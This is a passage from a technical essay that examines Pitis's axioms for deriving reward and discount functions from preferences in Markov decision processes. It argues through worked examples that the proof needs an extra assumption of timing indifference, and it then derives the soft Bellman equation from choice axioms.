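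The omission of Haskell's indifference requirement is more serious. Pitis groups two histories together if the ranking of plans is the same after both, even if every plan is worth twice as much after one as after the other. The Bellman relation averages utilities across different next states, so the doubling would affect the average. Grouping histories by their rankings makes the past irrelevant to choices within a state, but comparisons between states need a separate justification.

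### The seven axioms

For strict preference, the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms take the following form. L, M and N stand for any lotteries over prospects.

1. Asymmetry: if L ≻ M, then not M ≻ L.
2. Negative transitivity: if not L ≻ M, and not M ≻ N, then not L ≻ N.
3. Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every p above 0 and up to 1.
4. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.

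By the VNM theorem, the agent has a utility U(s, Π) for every prospect and ranks lotteries over prospects by their expected utility. Pitis argues only for asymmetry among these axioms and refers to the long debate about them. He adds three axioms for choice over time. In the axiom of dynamic consistency, T(s, a) is the lottery over next states after action a in state s, and (T(s, a), Π) is the lottery over prospects that results when Π starts from a state drawn from T(s, a).

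5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if Π and Ω generate the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω).
6. Dynamic consistency: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).
7. Horizon continuity: if Πₙ Ω is the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω from then on, U(s, Πₙ Ω) converges to U(s, Π) as n grows.

Under irrelevance of unrealisable actions, instructions that the agent will never carry out make no difference. For example, an owner who starts with a good machine and replaces it every period never has a worn one, so it doesn't matter what the policy prescribes for worn machines. The axiom also makes the notation aΠ unambiguous, because a rule for the first step must prescribe an action in every state, but the agent is in only one of them.

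Some goals violate it. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example by Abel and colleagues in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in a state that neither policy reaches. No reward that depends on the current state and action can express this goal. Bowling and colleagues exclude it too, because they rank policies by the histories those policies produce. The exclusion seems right if a goal concerns what happens, but not if the designer cares about the agent's dispositions for their own sake. The exclusion is compatible with Pitis's complaint about trajectories, because the breakdown that didn't happen could have happened, so the owner's plan for it is part of the random process and may affect the prospect's utility.

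In 2023 Pitis dropped this axiom by defining prospects as the random processes themselves. Two policies that generate the same process then give the same prospect, so indifference between them is automatic.

Dynamic consistency relates the agent's preferences just before an action to its preferences just after it, before nature has drawn the next state. Suppose the owner runs a good machine, which stays good with probability ¾. The owner compares two plans for the next period: run the machine whatever its condition, or replace it whatever its condition. Both plans follow the best policy after that. By the figures in the table, running is worth ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 26 = 36.5, and replacing is worth 30. Dynamic consistency requires the owner to prefer the plan to run, both before and after starting the machine. It doesn't require the owner to keep that preference after learning that the machine has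 worn out, when replacing is worth 30 and running only 26.

Haskell instead states dynamic consistency for the moment after the next state is drawn. If one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, the agent must find it at least as good beforehand. An agent that satisfies Pitis's axioms also meets this condition, because a plan that is at least as good in every state has at least as high an average. The converse fails because Haskell's condition doesn't require agents to average, so it can also hold for agents who violate independence.

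Horizon continuity is a mild form of impatience. Suppose the owner of a worn machine keeps it for n periods and then replaces every worn machine from then on. With the discount factor of 0.8, this plan is worth 10 + 20 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 26 for n = 1, about 16.6 for n = 5 and about 10.2 for n = 20. As n grows, the value approaches 10, the value of never replacing the machine.

An owner who cares only about average earnings in the very long run violates the axiom. Replacing every worn machine brings an average of 7.6 per period, and postponing this policy by n periods leaves the average at 7.6, however large n is. Never replacing brings an average of 2, so the values of the postponed policies do not approach the value of never replacing.

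### The proof

In Theorem 3, Pitis proves that there are functions R and Γ, with Γ always positive, such that the generalised Bellman relation holds for every state, action and continuation policy. The proof takes five steps.

1. Fix a state s and an action a. Each continuation policy Π now has two utilities. Let f(Π) = U(s, aΠ) be its utility before the action, and let g(Π) = E[U(s′, Π)] be its utility just after the action, when the agent doesn't yet know the next state.
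2. By dynamic consistency, f(Π) > f(Ω) if and only if g(Π) > g(Ω). The two functions rank all continuation policies in the same order.
3. Policies may randomise, so for any two continuation policies there is a third that follows one of them with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Pitis treats this third policy as a mixture in the sense of the VNM axioms. Both f and g then value it at the average of its parts.
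4. So f and g both represent the same preferences through expected utility. By the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem, one is a positive affine function of the other: f(Π) = α + βg(Π), with β positive.
5. The numbers α and β don't depend on Π. Call them R(s, a) and Γ(s, a). The argument works for every state and action, which completes the proof.

The fourth step requires the value before an action to be a straight-line function of the continuation's value just after it, so two points determine R and Γ. For example, suppose two continuations are worth 0 and 10 just after an action, and the corresponding plans are worth 3 and 11 before it. The continuation worth 0 gives R = 3, and the difference shrinks from 10 to 8, so Γ = 0.8.

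An even mixture of the two continuations is worth 5 after the action. Before the action, the plan with this mixture must be worth the average of 3 and 11, which is 7, or 3 + 0.8 × 5. After the action, the agent is indifferent between the mixture and any other continuation worth 5, whether or not that continuation involves randomising. By dynamic consistency, the agent was also indifferent before the action, so the plan with any such continuation is also worth 7.

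The same method works outside the interval from 0 to 10. If a continuation is worth 20, then the one worth 10 is as good as an even mixture of those worth 0 and 20. Before the action, 11 must therefore be the average of 3 and the unknown utility, so the unknown utility is 19. This point is again on the line, since 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19.

The argument also applies to the owner of the worn machine, whose three plans were worth 30, 36 and 40 after the replacement. Dynamic consistency alone allowed them to be worth 22, 24 and 30 before it. After the replacement, a mixture with a 60% chance of the plan worth 40 and a 40% chance of the plan worth 30 is worth 36, the same as the middle plan. Before the replacement, the mixture is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 22 = 26.8. The middle plan must have the same value, so it cannot be worth 24.

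Kreps and Porteus could not draw this conclusion because they let the agent care whether a coin is tossed before or after the action. Pitis's third step treats the two timings as equivalent. It is a separate question whether this is sound when the agent itself does the randomising. Pitis later restated the theorem for deterministic policies alone and said the proof applies unchanged, although a mixture of two deterministic policies is generally not deterministic.

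The proof doesn't use horizon continuity, but without it the theorem can hold with rewards that carry no information about preferences. The owner who cares only about long-run average earnings is an example. One period has no effect on that average, so the utility of any plan equals the expected utility of its continuation. The generalised Bellman relation then holds with R = 0 and Γ = 1 for every state and action, and the owner's preferences lie entirely in the continuation value, however many periods pass. Horizon continuity excludes such cases by making what happens in the first n steps decisive once n is large enough.

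### How much of R and Γ the preferences determine

The VNM theorem fixes U only up to its zero point and unit, so one has to ask what happens to R and Γ when these change. Let U′ = kU + b, with k positive. Multiplying the Bellman relation by k and adding b gives

U′(s, aΠ) = kR(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[kU(s′, Π)] + b

Since kU equals U′ − b, this becomes

U′(s, aΠ) = [kR(s, a) + b(1 − Γ(s, a))] + Γ(s, a) E[U′(s′, Π)]

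Multiplying all utilities by k and adding b leaves the discount unchanged and makes the reward kR + b(1 − Γ). In the example with R = 3 and Γ = 0.8, doubling all utilities and adding 10 gives a reward of 6 + 10 × 0.2 = 8. The continuations are then worth 10 and 30 and the plans 16 and 32, which agrees with the values computed from the new reward, 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 and 8 + 0.8 × 30 = 32.

The discount is therefore determined by the agent's preferences, while the reward also depends partly on the choice of utility scale. Even the sign of a reward depends on where zero is set. Adding −20 to all utilities turns the reward of 3 into −1. When Γ is the same everywhere, shifting the zero point changes all rewards by the same amount, so their order is preserved. When Γ varies, the order can change, and a designer who compares rewards across actions with different discounts may see differences that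 come only from the arbitrary choice of zero point. For example, if two actions both have a reward of 3 but have discounts of 0.8 and 0.5, adding 10 to all utilities changes their rewards to 5 and 8.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove a similar theorem for finite trajectories. They remove this freedom by giving the empty trajectory a utility of zero, which makes their rewards unique up to a positive scale factor. Pitis's prospects continue forever, so no empty prospect can serve as a natural zero.

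Γ is unique except when the agent is indifferent between all continuations after some action. In that case g takes a single value, so the line in the proof shrinks to a point, and many lines pass through a point. Suppose the owner can scrap the machine for good, leaving nothing to decide, and every continuation is worth 10. If scrapping is worth 11 beforehand, R = 3 and Γ = 0.8 fit, but so do R = 6 and Γ = 0.5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make the same exception for transitions after which every trajectory is as good as stopping.

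### Why an optimal policy can be stationary

The axioms also justify looking for stationary policies, which always choose in the same way in the same state. A policy is optimal if no policy is better from any starting state. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, even one that depends on history, then a stationary optimal policy exists too. He does not prove that an optimal policy exists.

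Let π be the rule that Π uses in its first step. The proof begins by delaying Π. The agent uses π for one step and then starts Π from the beginning, instead of continuing with the rest of Π. Whatever state comes next, starting Π there is at least as good as continuing, because Π is optimal from every state. It is therefore at least as good on average over the next states. By dynamic consistency, the delayed policy was already at least as good before the first action. Since nothing is better than Π, the delayed policy is optimal too. (If π randomises over its first action, the argument applies to each action it may choose.)

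The agent can delay Π again in the same way, so using π for n steps and then starting Π is optimal for every n. By horizon continuity, the utility of these policies converges to that of using π forever. Each of them is at least as good as Π, so using π forever is too, and the stationary policy π is optimal.

Suppose, for example, that two suppliers sell equally good machines at the same price, and the owner follows an optimal policy of alternating between them. Delaying this policy repeatedly turns it into always buying from whichever supplier came first, which is just as good.

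The last step can fail if horizon continuity does not hold. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent can either wait for a reward of 0 or collect a prize worth 1 and finish. Waiting n times and then collecting the prize is optimal for any n ≥ 1. The first action in each of these plans is to wait, but an agent that always repeats that action never gets the prize.

Whether a policy is stationary depends on how the states are defined. The agent that works and plays does best by playing on the first day and working every day after that. No stationary policy does this on the original process, which has only one state. The same policy is stationary on the internal process, where the state includes the number of days that have passed.

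### Comparing different starting states

The VNM axioms apply to lotteries over all prospects, so they require the agent to compare (s, Π) with (z, Ω) even when s and z are different states. An agent never faces that choice, because in state s it can only choose between policies that start in s. Pitis concedes this and adds that there is no obvious way to express preferences over abstract prospects empirically.

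In reply, Pitis borrows the "veil of ignorance" that John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to think about justice, in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. He imagines a hypothetical state from which the agent chooses between lotteries over prospects. He thinks this choice is not wholly hypothetical, because the agent's designer faces a similar one. The designer can give the agent any internal state, including any beliefs about its history, and may not know which hardware states correspond to which histories. In 2023 Pitis expressed the same idea by placing an extra state s₀ before every prospect, so that all prospects start from the same state. Markov preference then allows one to ignore s₀.

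The reply gives the comparisons a meaning, at least for artificial agents with a designer, but it doesn't provide a way to infer them from the agent's behavior. Suppose a second owner in the replacement problem assigns 100 more than the first to every prospect that starts with a worn machine. Both owners have a discount of 0.8, and their rewards are as follows.

| Action | Reward for the first owner | Reward for the second owner |
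|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 10 | −10 |
| Run a worn machine | 2 | 22 |
| Replace a worn machine | −2 | 98 |

Under the best policy, the second owner values a good machine at 40 and a worn one at 130. Behind the veil of ignorance, this owner would rather start with the worn machine, while the first owner would rather start with the good one. The two still make the same choices in every situation that can arise, because adding a constant to the value of every option that starts in a given state doesn't change how those options compare. Preferences behind the veil therefore determine which rewards are correct, but the preferences that do so have no effect on behaviour.

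We can infer some comparisons between states from behaviour. Running a good machine may leave it good or worn, so the owner must weigh a better plan for one outcome against a better plan for the other. From these choices we can infer how large a unit of utility is in one state compared with the other.

If the outcome of every action is certain, even this evidence is missing. Suppose an agent moves from room A to room B and back, with a discount of 0.8 at each step. If we double all utilities in room B, the agent makes the same choices in each room, but the discount becomes 0.4 on the way to B and 1.6 on the way back. Only the product of the two discounts, 0.64, stays the same. Without comparisons between the rooms, there is no fact about how much the agent discounts at each step.

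Pitis ran into this problem with the agent that works and plays. Once its preferences depend on history, the original argument for comparing different starting points no longer applies. Consistency over time determines only the ratio of the weights on play and work after the first day, which is 0.5 to 0.9. The agent would make the same choices with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 and a combined discount of 1 as with weights of 1 and 1.8 and a combined discount of 0.5. To choose between such settings, one could extend the veil of ignorance to historical prospects, adopt the higher of the two original discounts, or make the weights sum to 1 at every step. Pitis regards this choice as a normative question, leaves it open, and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

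## Why does the proof need stochastic policies?

Dynamic consistency makes an agent rank continuation plans the same way before an action as just after it. To show that the value before the action is linear in the continuation value, Pitis adds that preferences over the plans "are cardinal because Π may be stochastic". Without this, the proof would give only a recursion of the kind Kreps and Porteus found, in which the continuation value can enter nonlinearly.

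### The same ranking and the same odds

Fix a state s and an action a. As in the proof, let f(Π) be the utility of a plan before the action and g(Π) its expected utility just after it. By the argument that Kreps and Porteus used, dynamic consistency makes f depend on the plan only through g, by way of a strictly increasing function φ:

U(s, aΠ) = φ(E[U(s′, Π)])

We can't learn anything more about φ from rankings of individual plans. Pitis compares his theorem to a lemma of Kreps and Porteus, and describes his version as recursive and affine. Dynamic consistency explains the recursion, but not why φ is affine (its graph is a straight line).

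A traveller is about to board a night train to a town with a hostel, an inn and a hotel. On arrival, a night in each is worth 0, 36 and 100 respectively. Before boarding, the plans to stay in them are worth 0, 6 and 10, the square roots of those values, so the order is the same at both times. With only the hostel and the hotel, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.1 would fit, because a straight line passes through any two points. But on that line the plan to stay at the inn is worth 3.6 before boarding instead of 6, so no reward and discount fit all three plans.

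The curve has a meaning because the traveller also compares lotteries. Before boarding, the traveller finds the plan to stay at the inn exactly as good as an immediate draw with a 60% chance of the hotel and a 40% chance of the hostel. On arrival, the equivalent draw has a 36% chance of the hotel.

The graph of φ is a straight line exactly when such odds agree. Take three plans whose values after the action are g₁ < g₂ < g₃. Suppose that after the action the agent is indifferent between the middle plan and a lottery that gives the best plan with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Then

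g₂ = pg₃ + (1 − p)g₁

If the agent is indifferent at the same p before the action, then also

φ(g₂) = pφ(g₃) + (1 − p)φ(g₁)

The point for the middle plan therefore lies on the line through the other two. If this holds for every set of three plans, all the points lie on one line, with intercept R(s, a) and slope Γ(s, a).

Pitis states dynamic consistency as a condition on pairs of plans, without mentioning lotteries over plans. Random policies seem to fill this gap because they allow a plan to be random. "Go to the hotel with probability 0.36 and otherwise to the hostel" is a plan, and on arrival it is worth 36, the same as the inn. By dynamic consistency, the traveller must also be indifferent between this plan and the inn before boarding. If the random plan's value before boarding is the average of its parts, 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, the inn must also be worth 3.6, and the curve becomes a straight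 line.

The argument depends on that last condition. Without it, the traveller can value the random plan at √36 = 6 before boarding. This is also the value of the inn, so dynamic consistency holds even though the curve remains.

### Checking the traveller against the axioms

The traveller is an invented case, so we should check it against each axiom. Suppose that the train is the only action available at the start and that the process ends after one night in town. On arrival, the traveller values a random plan at the average value of the lodgings it may lead to. Before boarding, the traveller values any plan, random or not, at the square root of its value on arrival. The traveller ranks lotteries over prospects by their expected utility.

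- Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity hold because the traveller ranks lotteries over prospects by an average. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows any numbers as the utilities of individual prospects, including square roots.
- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions holds because the value of a policy depends only on where the traveller starts and on the probability of ending up in each lodging. Policies that generate the same process have the same value.
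- Dynamic consistency holds because the square root is strictly increasing. Once the traveller has chosen a lodging, there is nothing left to rank.
- Horizon continuity holds because only two steps matter. Following a policy for two steps or more is the same as following it forever.
- Markov preference, the additional assumption that the past doesn't affect preferences over prospects, holds because the traveller values the lodgings in the same way however they reached the town.

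The traveller thus satisfies all seven axioms and Markov preference, but not the generalised Bellman relation. The proof fails at Pitis's claim that prospects beginning with the same action are closed under mixtures. He defines a lottery as a probability distribution over prospects. A fair draw between the hotel plan and the hostel plan puts half of the probability on each of two prospects. The plan to toss a fair coin on arrival is a single prospect. The axioms allow the traveller to value them differently:

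| Option | Utility before boarding | Utility on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the inn | 6 | 36 |
| Toss a fair coin on arrival for the hotel or the hostel | √50 ≈ 7.07 | 50 |
| Toss a fair coin before boarding for the hotel or the hostel | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | 100 or 0, depending on the toss |

Independence can't rule this out, because it concerns lotteries over prospects and the plan to toss on arrival is itself a prospect. The axiom on unrealisable actions comes closer, since it makes the agent indifferent between two prospects that generate the same process, but it doesn't compare a prospect with a lottery over prospects. Extending the axiom to such comparisons would rule this out, and would also require the traveller not to care when the coin is tossed.

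One could instead read Pitis's remark as a definition, under which a random policy is a lottery over the plans it mixes. The theorem is then valid. But the policy that tosses a coin on arrival counts as a lottery both before boarding and on arrival, so the definition removes the difference between the two times. This is the reduction of compound lotteries applied across an interval in which something happens, which is the same as timing indifference. The traveller's φ is concave, so they prefer the late toss, as the Kreps-Porteus theory predicts.

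Chew and Epstein (1989) study consumption over several periods in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*. They likewise attribute the recursion to consistency and its linearity to timing indifference.

They also warn about the usual way of explaining independence and reduction. Textbooks often describe a mixture as a lottery in two stages, with time passing between them, although the formal axioms do not involve time. Chew and Epstein therefore treat consistency and timing indifference as separate axioms for choices in real time. Reduction is easy to accept when the two stages are only a way of describing one draw, but in the traveller's case a night separates the two possible tosses.

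### Does Kuhn's theorem close the gap?

A defender of Pitis's step could cite Kuhn's theorem, a classic result in game theory about two kinds of random strategy. A mixed strategy draws a deterministic strategy at the start and follows it throughout. A behavioural strategy chooses an action at random at each step, with probabilities that may depend on the history. The theorem states that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) defines perfect recall, roughly, as remembering at each decision what one knew and did at earlier ones. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, discuss the theorem for stochastic games, which include MDPs as the one-player case. Pitis's policies may depend on the full record of states and actions, so the theorem applies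 to them.

Suppose the traveller stays for two nights and randomly draws one of three plans before leaving home: the hotel on both nights with probability 1/2, the hotel and then the inn with probability 1/4, or the hostel on both nights with probability 1/4. The traveller can get the same probabilities by randomising along the way. On the first night they choose the hotel with probability 3/4 and otherwise the hostel. After a night in the hotel, they stay there with probability 2/3 and otherwise move to the inn. After a night in the hostel, they stay there. The probability of two nights in the hotel is then 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the other two outcomes each have probability 1/4.

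The general rule works like updating on evidence. After any history, it keeps only the plans that would have led to the actions taken so far. The probability of each next action is the share of those plans' total probability that belongs to plans prescribing it. If the original plans are random, the rule also weights each plan by the probability it gave to the past actions. The probabilities of the environment's moves cancel because they are the same under every plan.

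This policy needs memory. If the town counts as the same state on both nights, a stationary policy must use the same probabilities each night. It can't keep hostel guests at the hostel while letting hotel guests choose between the hotel and the inn. Therefore, the set of stationary random policies is not closed under mixtures, even for someone who doesn't care about timing, and the proof needs policies that depend on history.

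The theorem's other direction, which matches each random policy with a mixture, requires mixtures that Pitis's lotteries do not include. Main and Randour give the example of a strategy that tosses a coin in every round forever. It can generate infinitely many sequences of actions, so only a mixture of infinitely many deterministic strategies can match it. Pitis's lotteries have finitely many possible outcomes, so none matches this policy. This doesn't affect his proof, which only needs a random policy to match each mixture of two plans. Main and Randour show that when strategies have finite memory, this direction still holds but the reverse fails.

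Kuhn's theorem therefore provides the random policy that the proof needs, but it doesn't determine that policy's value. Main and Randour call two strategies outcome-equivalent if they give the same probability distribution over complete records of states and actions. In the example with one night in town, a coin toss before boarding and a coin toss on arrival are outcome-equivalent because both lead to the hotel half of the time and to the hostel otherwise. However, the traveller spends the night on the train knowing where they will stay only if the toss is early. Equal distributions imply equal value only for someone whose preferences depend only on the distribution. Such a person is indifferent to timing by assumption, so the theorem can't justify timing indifference.

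### Two ways to repair the proof

The more economical repair is to state dynamic consistency for lotteries over continuations. Let L and M be lotteries over continuation policies. Write aL for the lottery over prospects (s, aΠ) in which a draw from L selects Π before the action. Write (T(s, a), L) for the lottery just after the action, in which independent draws select the next state and Π. The stronger axiom is:

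aL ≻ aM if and only if (T(s, a), L) ≻ (T(s, a), M)

The agent values L at the average of f before the action and at the average of g after it. By the axiom, both averages represent the same ranking of lotteries over continuations. The uniqueness part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then makes f a positive affine function of g, which is the generalised Bellman relation. This version of the proof doesn't use random policies. It needs mixtures, but L and M can be lotteries over deterministic plans, so the agent's own policy doesn't have to produce them.

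Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build their theory for finite trajectories in this way. Under their memorylessness axiom, putting the same past in front of two lotteries doesn't change their ranking. They treat a transition followed by a lottery as a lottery over the extended trajectories, and they reduce compound lotteries from the start. The affine form therefore follows from uniqueness, without a step like Pitis's.

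The traveller violates the stronger axiom. On arrival, they prefer an immediate fair draw between the hotel and the hostel to the inn, by 50 to 36. Before boarding, they prefer the inn to an immediate fair draw, by 6 to 5. Dynamic consistency is usually attractive because it rules out making a plan and later preferring a different one, but the traveller never does this. Before boarding, they prefer the plan to draw on arrival to the inn, by 7.07 to 6, and on arrival they still prefer the draw.

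Chew and Epstein defend their consistency axiom by pointing to regret. In their axiom, a coin toss now decides whether a person will face a particular prospect later, and the person should want that prospect to be the one they will prefer when the time comes. Otherwise they would, with positive probability, regret their choice. The traveller also satisfies this axiom, because improving a lodging on arrival always improves the plan to stay there. The regret argument therefore supports Pitis's axiom as he wrote it, but not the stronger version his theorem requires.

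The alternative is to assume timing indifference explicitly. Let N be the policy that, just after the action, selects Π with probability p and otherwise Ω. Timing indifference means that the agent is indifferent between (s, aN) and the lottery p(s, aΠ) + (1 − p)(s, aΩ). The proof must also assume that, just after the action, the value of N is the probability-weighted average of the values of Π and Ω. This second assumption concerns whether the agent treats its own randomising like a lottery that someone else conducts. With both assumptions, φ satisfies the equation that made the Kreps-Porteus aggregator a straight line, and Pitis's original argument works.

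How restrictive it is to assume indifference to when uncertainty is resolved depends on what one thinks of people who aren't indifferent. Chew and Epstein describe a doctoral student about to leave for a month's holiday, who can learn the result of already graded exams before leaving or after coming back. Some people would want to know before leaving and others wouldn't, and Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in either choice. They expect indifference to be more common if the student is instead waiting to hear which of two equally attractive schools has made a job offer. In the traveller example, a coin toss between two equally good hotels likewise has the same value before boarding whenever it takes place, since √100 and the average of two √100s are both 10. The curve in φ matters only for mixtures of plans that differ in value.

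These examples make it hard to argue that rationality requires timing indifference. Kubler and colleagues also treat it as separate from time consistency, and look for conditions under which a person can have both properties while their attitude to time stays separate from their attitude to risk. Timing indifference is easier to defend as a modelling choice, since a modeller may have good reasons to leave out a preference for knowing or not knowing for its own sake.

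### The version with deterministic policies

In his 2026 paper, Pitis calls prospects with deterministic policies base prospects. He describes a lottery over them as an external randomisation that nature carries out before execution begins. Dynamic consistency again compares single plans, and he states that his earlier proof "applies unchanged".

It can't apply unchanged, because the earlier proof obtained its mixtures from random policies and base prospects exclude these. The traveller gives a cleaner counterexample here than in the original theory. The three deterministic plans are worth 0, 36 and 100 on arrival and 0, 6 and 10 before boarding. These values satisfy both of the axioms from which Pitis derives the relation, and no R and γ fit them. (He also assumes at least three actions, which we can supply by letting the traveller choose between three identical carriages.)

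Chance in the environment doesn't help either. Suppose the hotel has a free room with probability 0.36, and a traveller who finds it full has to go to the hostel. Trying the hotel is then a deterministic plan with an expected value of 36 on arrival. Before boarding, dynamic consistency makes this plan as good as the inn, which is worth 6. But dynamic consistency doesn't cover a draw before boarding with the same odds, which is worth 3.6. Neither axiom connects the environment's draws after the action, which are averaged inside φ, with its draws before the action, which are averaged outside φ.

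Pitis also can't reuse the mixture step from his 2019 proof in the 2026 paper, because that step requires treating a random policy as the same object as an external lottery with the same distribution over outcomes. He now argues that an agent should weakly prefer the random policy, since an agent that does its own randomising keeps the ability to deviate. He allows the random policy to be worth strictly more, which makes room for his soft Bellman equation.

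Stating dynamic consistency for lotteries over continuations solves the problem and keeps that distinction. Nature draws a deterministic plan either just before the action or just after it, and the agent ranks such draws the same way at both times without randomising itself. Pitis already makes a separate assumption to extend the Bellman relation from deterministic continuations to states where the agent will choose at random, and the rest of his argument takes the relation as given. Strengthening dynamic consistency would therefore leave his later results intact.

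## What if the agent's own randomising is not treated as a lottery?

If independence covers only the environment's randomness, it no longer determines what a random policy is worth. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis uses this freedom to justify the soft Bellman equation, which is already common in reinforcement learning. The ordinary equation sets a state's value equal to that of its best action, which the agent takes. Under the soft equation, the agent takes every action with some probability, and a state is worth more than its best action.

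The probabilities follow the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and following the same policy afterwards. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is near zero the agent chooses almost evenly, and when β is large it nearly always takes the best action. When Pitis extended his results on work and play to softmax policies in 2023, he gave only practical reasons and remarked that a clear justification would be of great value.

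### Chance and choice

Suppose an agent can take one of three routes, worth 10, 9 and 9, and that β = ln 2, so each extra unit of value doubles the odds that the agent picks a route. The agent takes the best route with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. If this random choice counts as a lottery, independence implies that it is worth the average, 9.5. An agent with only the best route would get 10, so the two extra options make the agent worse off.

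The soft Bellman equation adds a bonus to the average:

V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + H(π)/β

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy of the policy, which increases as the agent spreads its choices more evenly. The bonus for the three routes is 1.5, which brings the total to 11. Independence implies that a mixture can't be worth more than its best component, so the bonus violates independence wherever the agent randomises.

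Pitis responds by separating chance from choice. When nature draws the next state, the agent has no control over the outcome, and independence applies. But an agent choosing an action can still deviate until it acts, so Pitis allows a random policy to be worth more than the matching lottery. For example, an agent that is still learning can adapt its choice to its latest estimates. He interprets the entropy bonus as the value of the option to deviate.

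Learning is a good reason to value flexibility, but an agent in a fully known MDP has nothing left to learn. If new estimates might arrive before the agent acts, the state can include them, and the ordinary maximum then captures their value, as it did when the machine's owner could hear from an inspector. Pitis himself proves that, when all discounts are below 1, lowering β never raises the agent's expected return excluding the bonus.

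### Axioms for choosing at random

Pitis's separate assumption about states where the agent will choose at random is that the Bellman relation holds there with the same R and γ as for deterministic continuations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of being in s′ with a choice to make. The agent still averages V(s′) over nature's draw of s′, but how V(s′) depends on the available actions remains open. The averaging is a substantial assumption, because preferences over deterministic plans do not restrict how the agent compares a future choice with a future plan.

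Pitis then imposes four conditions on choice from a menu (a set of available actions). A menu with one action is worth that action's Q-value. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns changes to a menu, whereas von Neumann-Morgenstern independence concerns mixtures.

- Policy IIA: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values.
- Value IIA: in a menu of two or more actions, an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
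- Policy monotonicity: an action with a higher Q-value has a strictly higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: raising Q-values never lowers the value of the menu.

Duncan Luce's 1959 IIA condition requires only that the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities stay the same in every menu containing both. Policy IIA contains several further assumptions, which Breitmoser separates in *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (2018). He derives softmax choice from IIA together with indifference to adding a constant to all utilities, to relabelling the options, and to changing the utilities of third options. He finds that people in typical experiments seem to violate the conditions on relabelling and third options, but not IIA or the condition on adding a constant. This evidence doesn't refute Pitis, who wants to prescribe how an agent should choose, but it does show which parts of Policy IIA most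 need a defence.

Policy monotonicity is also stronger than the "minimal rationality condition" Pitis calls it. An agent that always takes the best action violates it, because the condition requires a route worth 9 to be more likely than one worth 5, and the agent gives both probability zero when a better route is available. The axioms therefore can't persuade anyone who wasn't already willing to randomise. Pitis accepts that choosing between the soft and the ordinary equation is a design decision.

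### From the axioms to the soft equation

The proof begins with the policy. Suppose the agent is three times as likely to take a as b when a is worth 1 more, and that c is worth 1 less than b. The odds are then 3 to 1 between a and b, and 3 to 1 between b and c, so they must be 9 to 1 between a and c. By Policy IIA, every difference of 2 now gives odds of 9 to 1. If ψ(d) denotes the odds for a difference of d, the general condition is

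ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂)

The only strictly increasing solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β positive, which is the softmax policy. With only two actions, there is no third action to link the odds, so other rules also satisfy Policy IIA, such as one that computes the probabilities from a normal distribution.

The next step finds the value of a menu. By Value IIA and monotonicity, the value lost by removing an action is an increasing function f of its probability. One can build a menu of two actions, with Q-values q₁ and q₂, by starting from either of them:

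V = q₁ + f(π₂) = q₂ + f(π₁)

Under softmax, q₁ − q₂ equals ln(π₁/π₂)/β, so

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))

The function f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β solves this equation, but it isn't the only solution. If β = 1, for example, one can add p(1 − p)/2, because that term is the same for p and 1 − p and cancels. A third action removes this freedom. Starting from action 1, adding 2 and then 3 must give the same value as adding 3 and then 2:

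f(π₂/(1 − π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1 − π₂)) + f(π₂)

The fraction π₂/(1 − π₃) is the probability of action 2 before action 3 is added to the menu, because Policy IIA preserves the ratio of the probabilities of actions 1 and 2.

The logarithmic solution also satisfies this equation. Let h be the difference between any other solution and the logarithmic one. Then h satisfies the three-action equation, takes the same value at p and 1 − p, and equals zero at p = 0. Pitis also shows that h is continuous. Suppose h has a positive maximum M at some p₀. Setting π₂ = p₀(1 − p₀) and π₃ = p₀ makes the left side 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M, and one of them is h(p₀(1 − p₀)). Repeating the argument gives a sequence of probabilities that tends to zero, with h equal to M at each one. This contradicts the continuity of h, since h is zero at p = 0. The same reasoning excludes a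 negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere.

Removing an action with probability p therefore always costs −ln(1 − p)/β. In the example, removing the best route costs 1 and leaves two routes that are together worth 10. Removing one of the others costs about 0.42. Adding up a whole menu in this way gives

V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βq(a))

For the softmax policy this equals the average Q-value plus the entropy bonus. Substituting the extended Bellman relation for q gives the soft Bellman equation:

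V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β{R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′)]})

where the sum runs over the actions a. If every discount stays below some number smaller than 1, the equation has exactly one solution for each β.

### The same choices with other values

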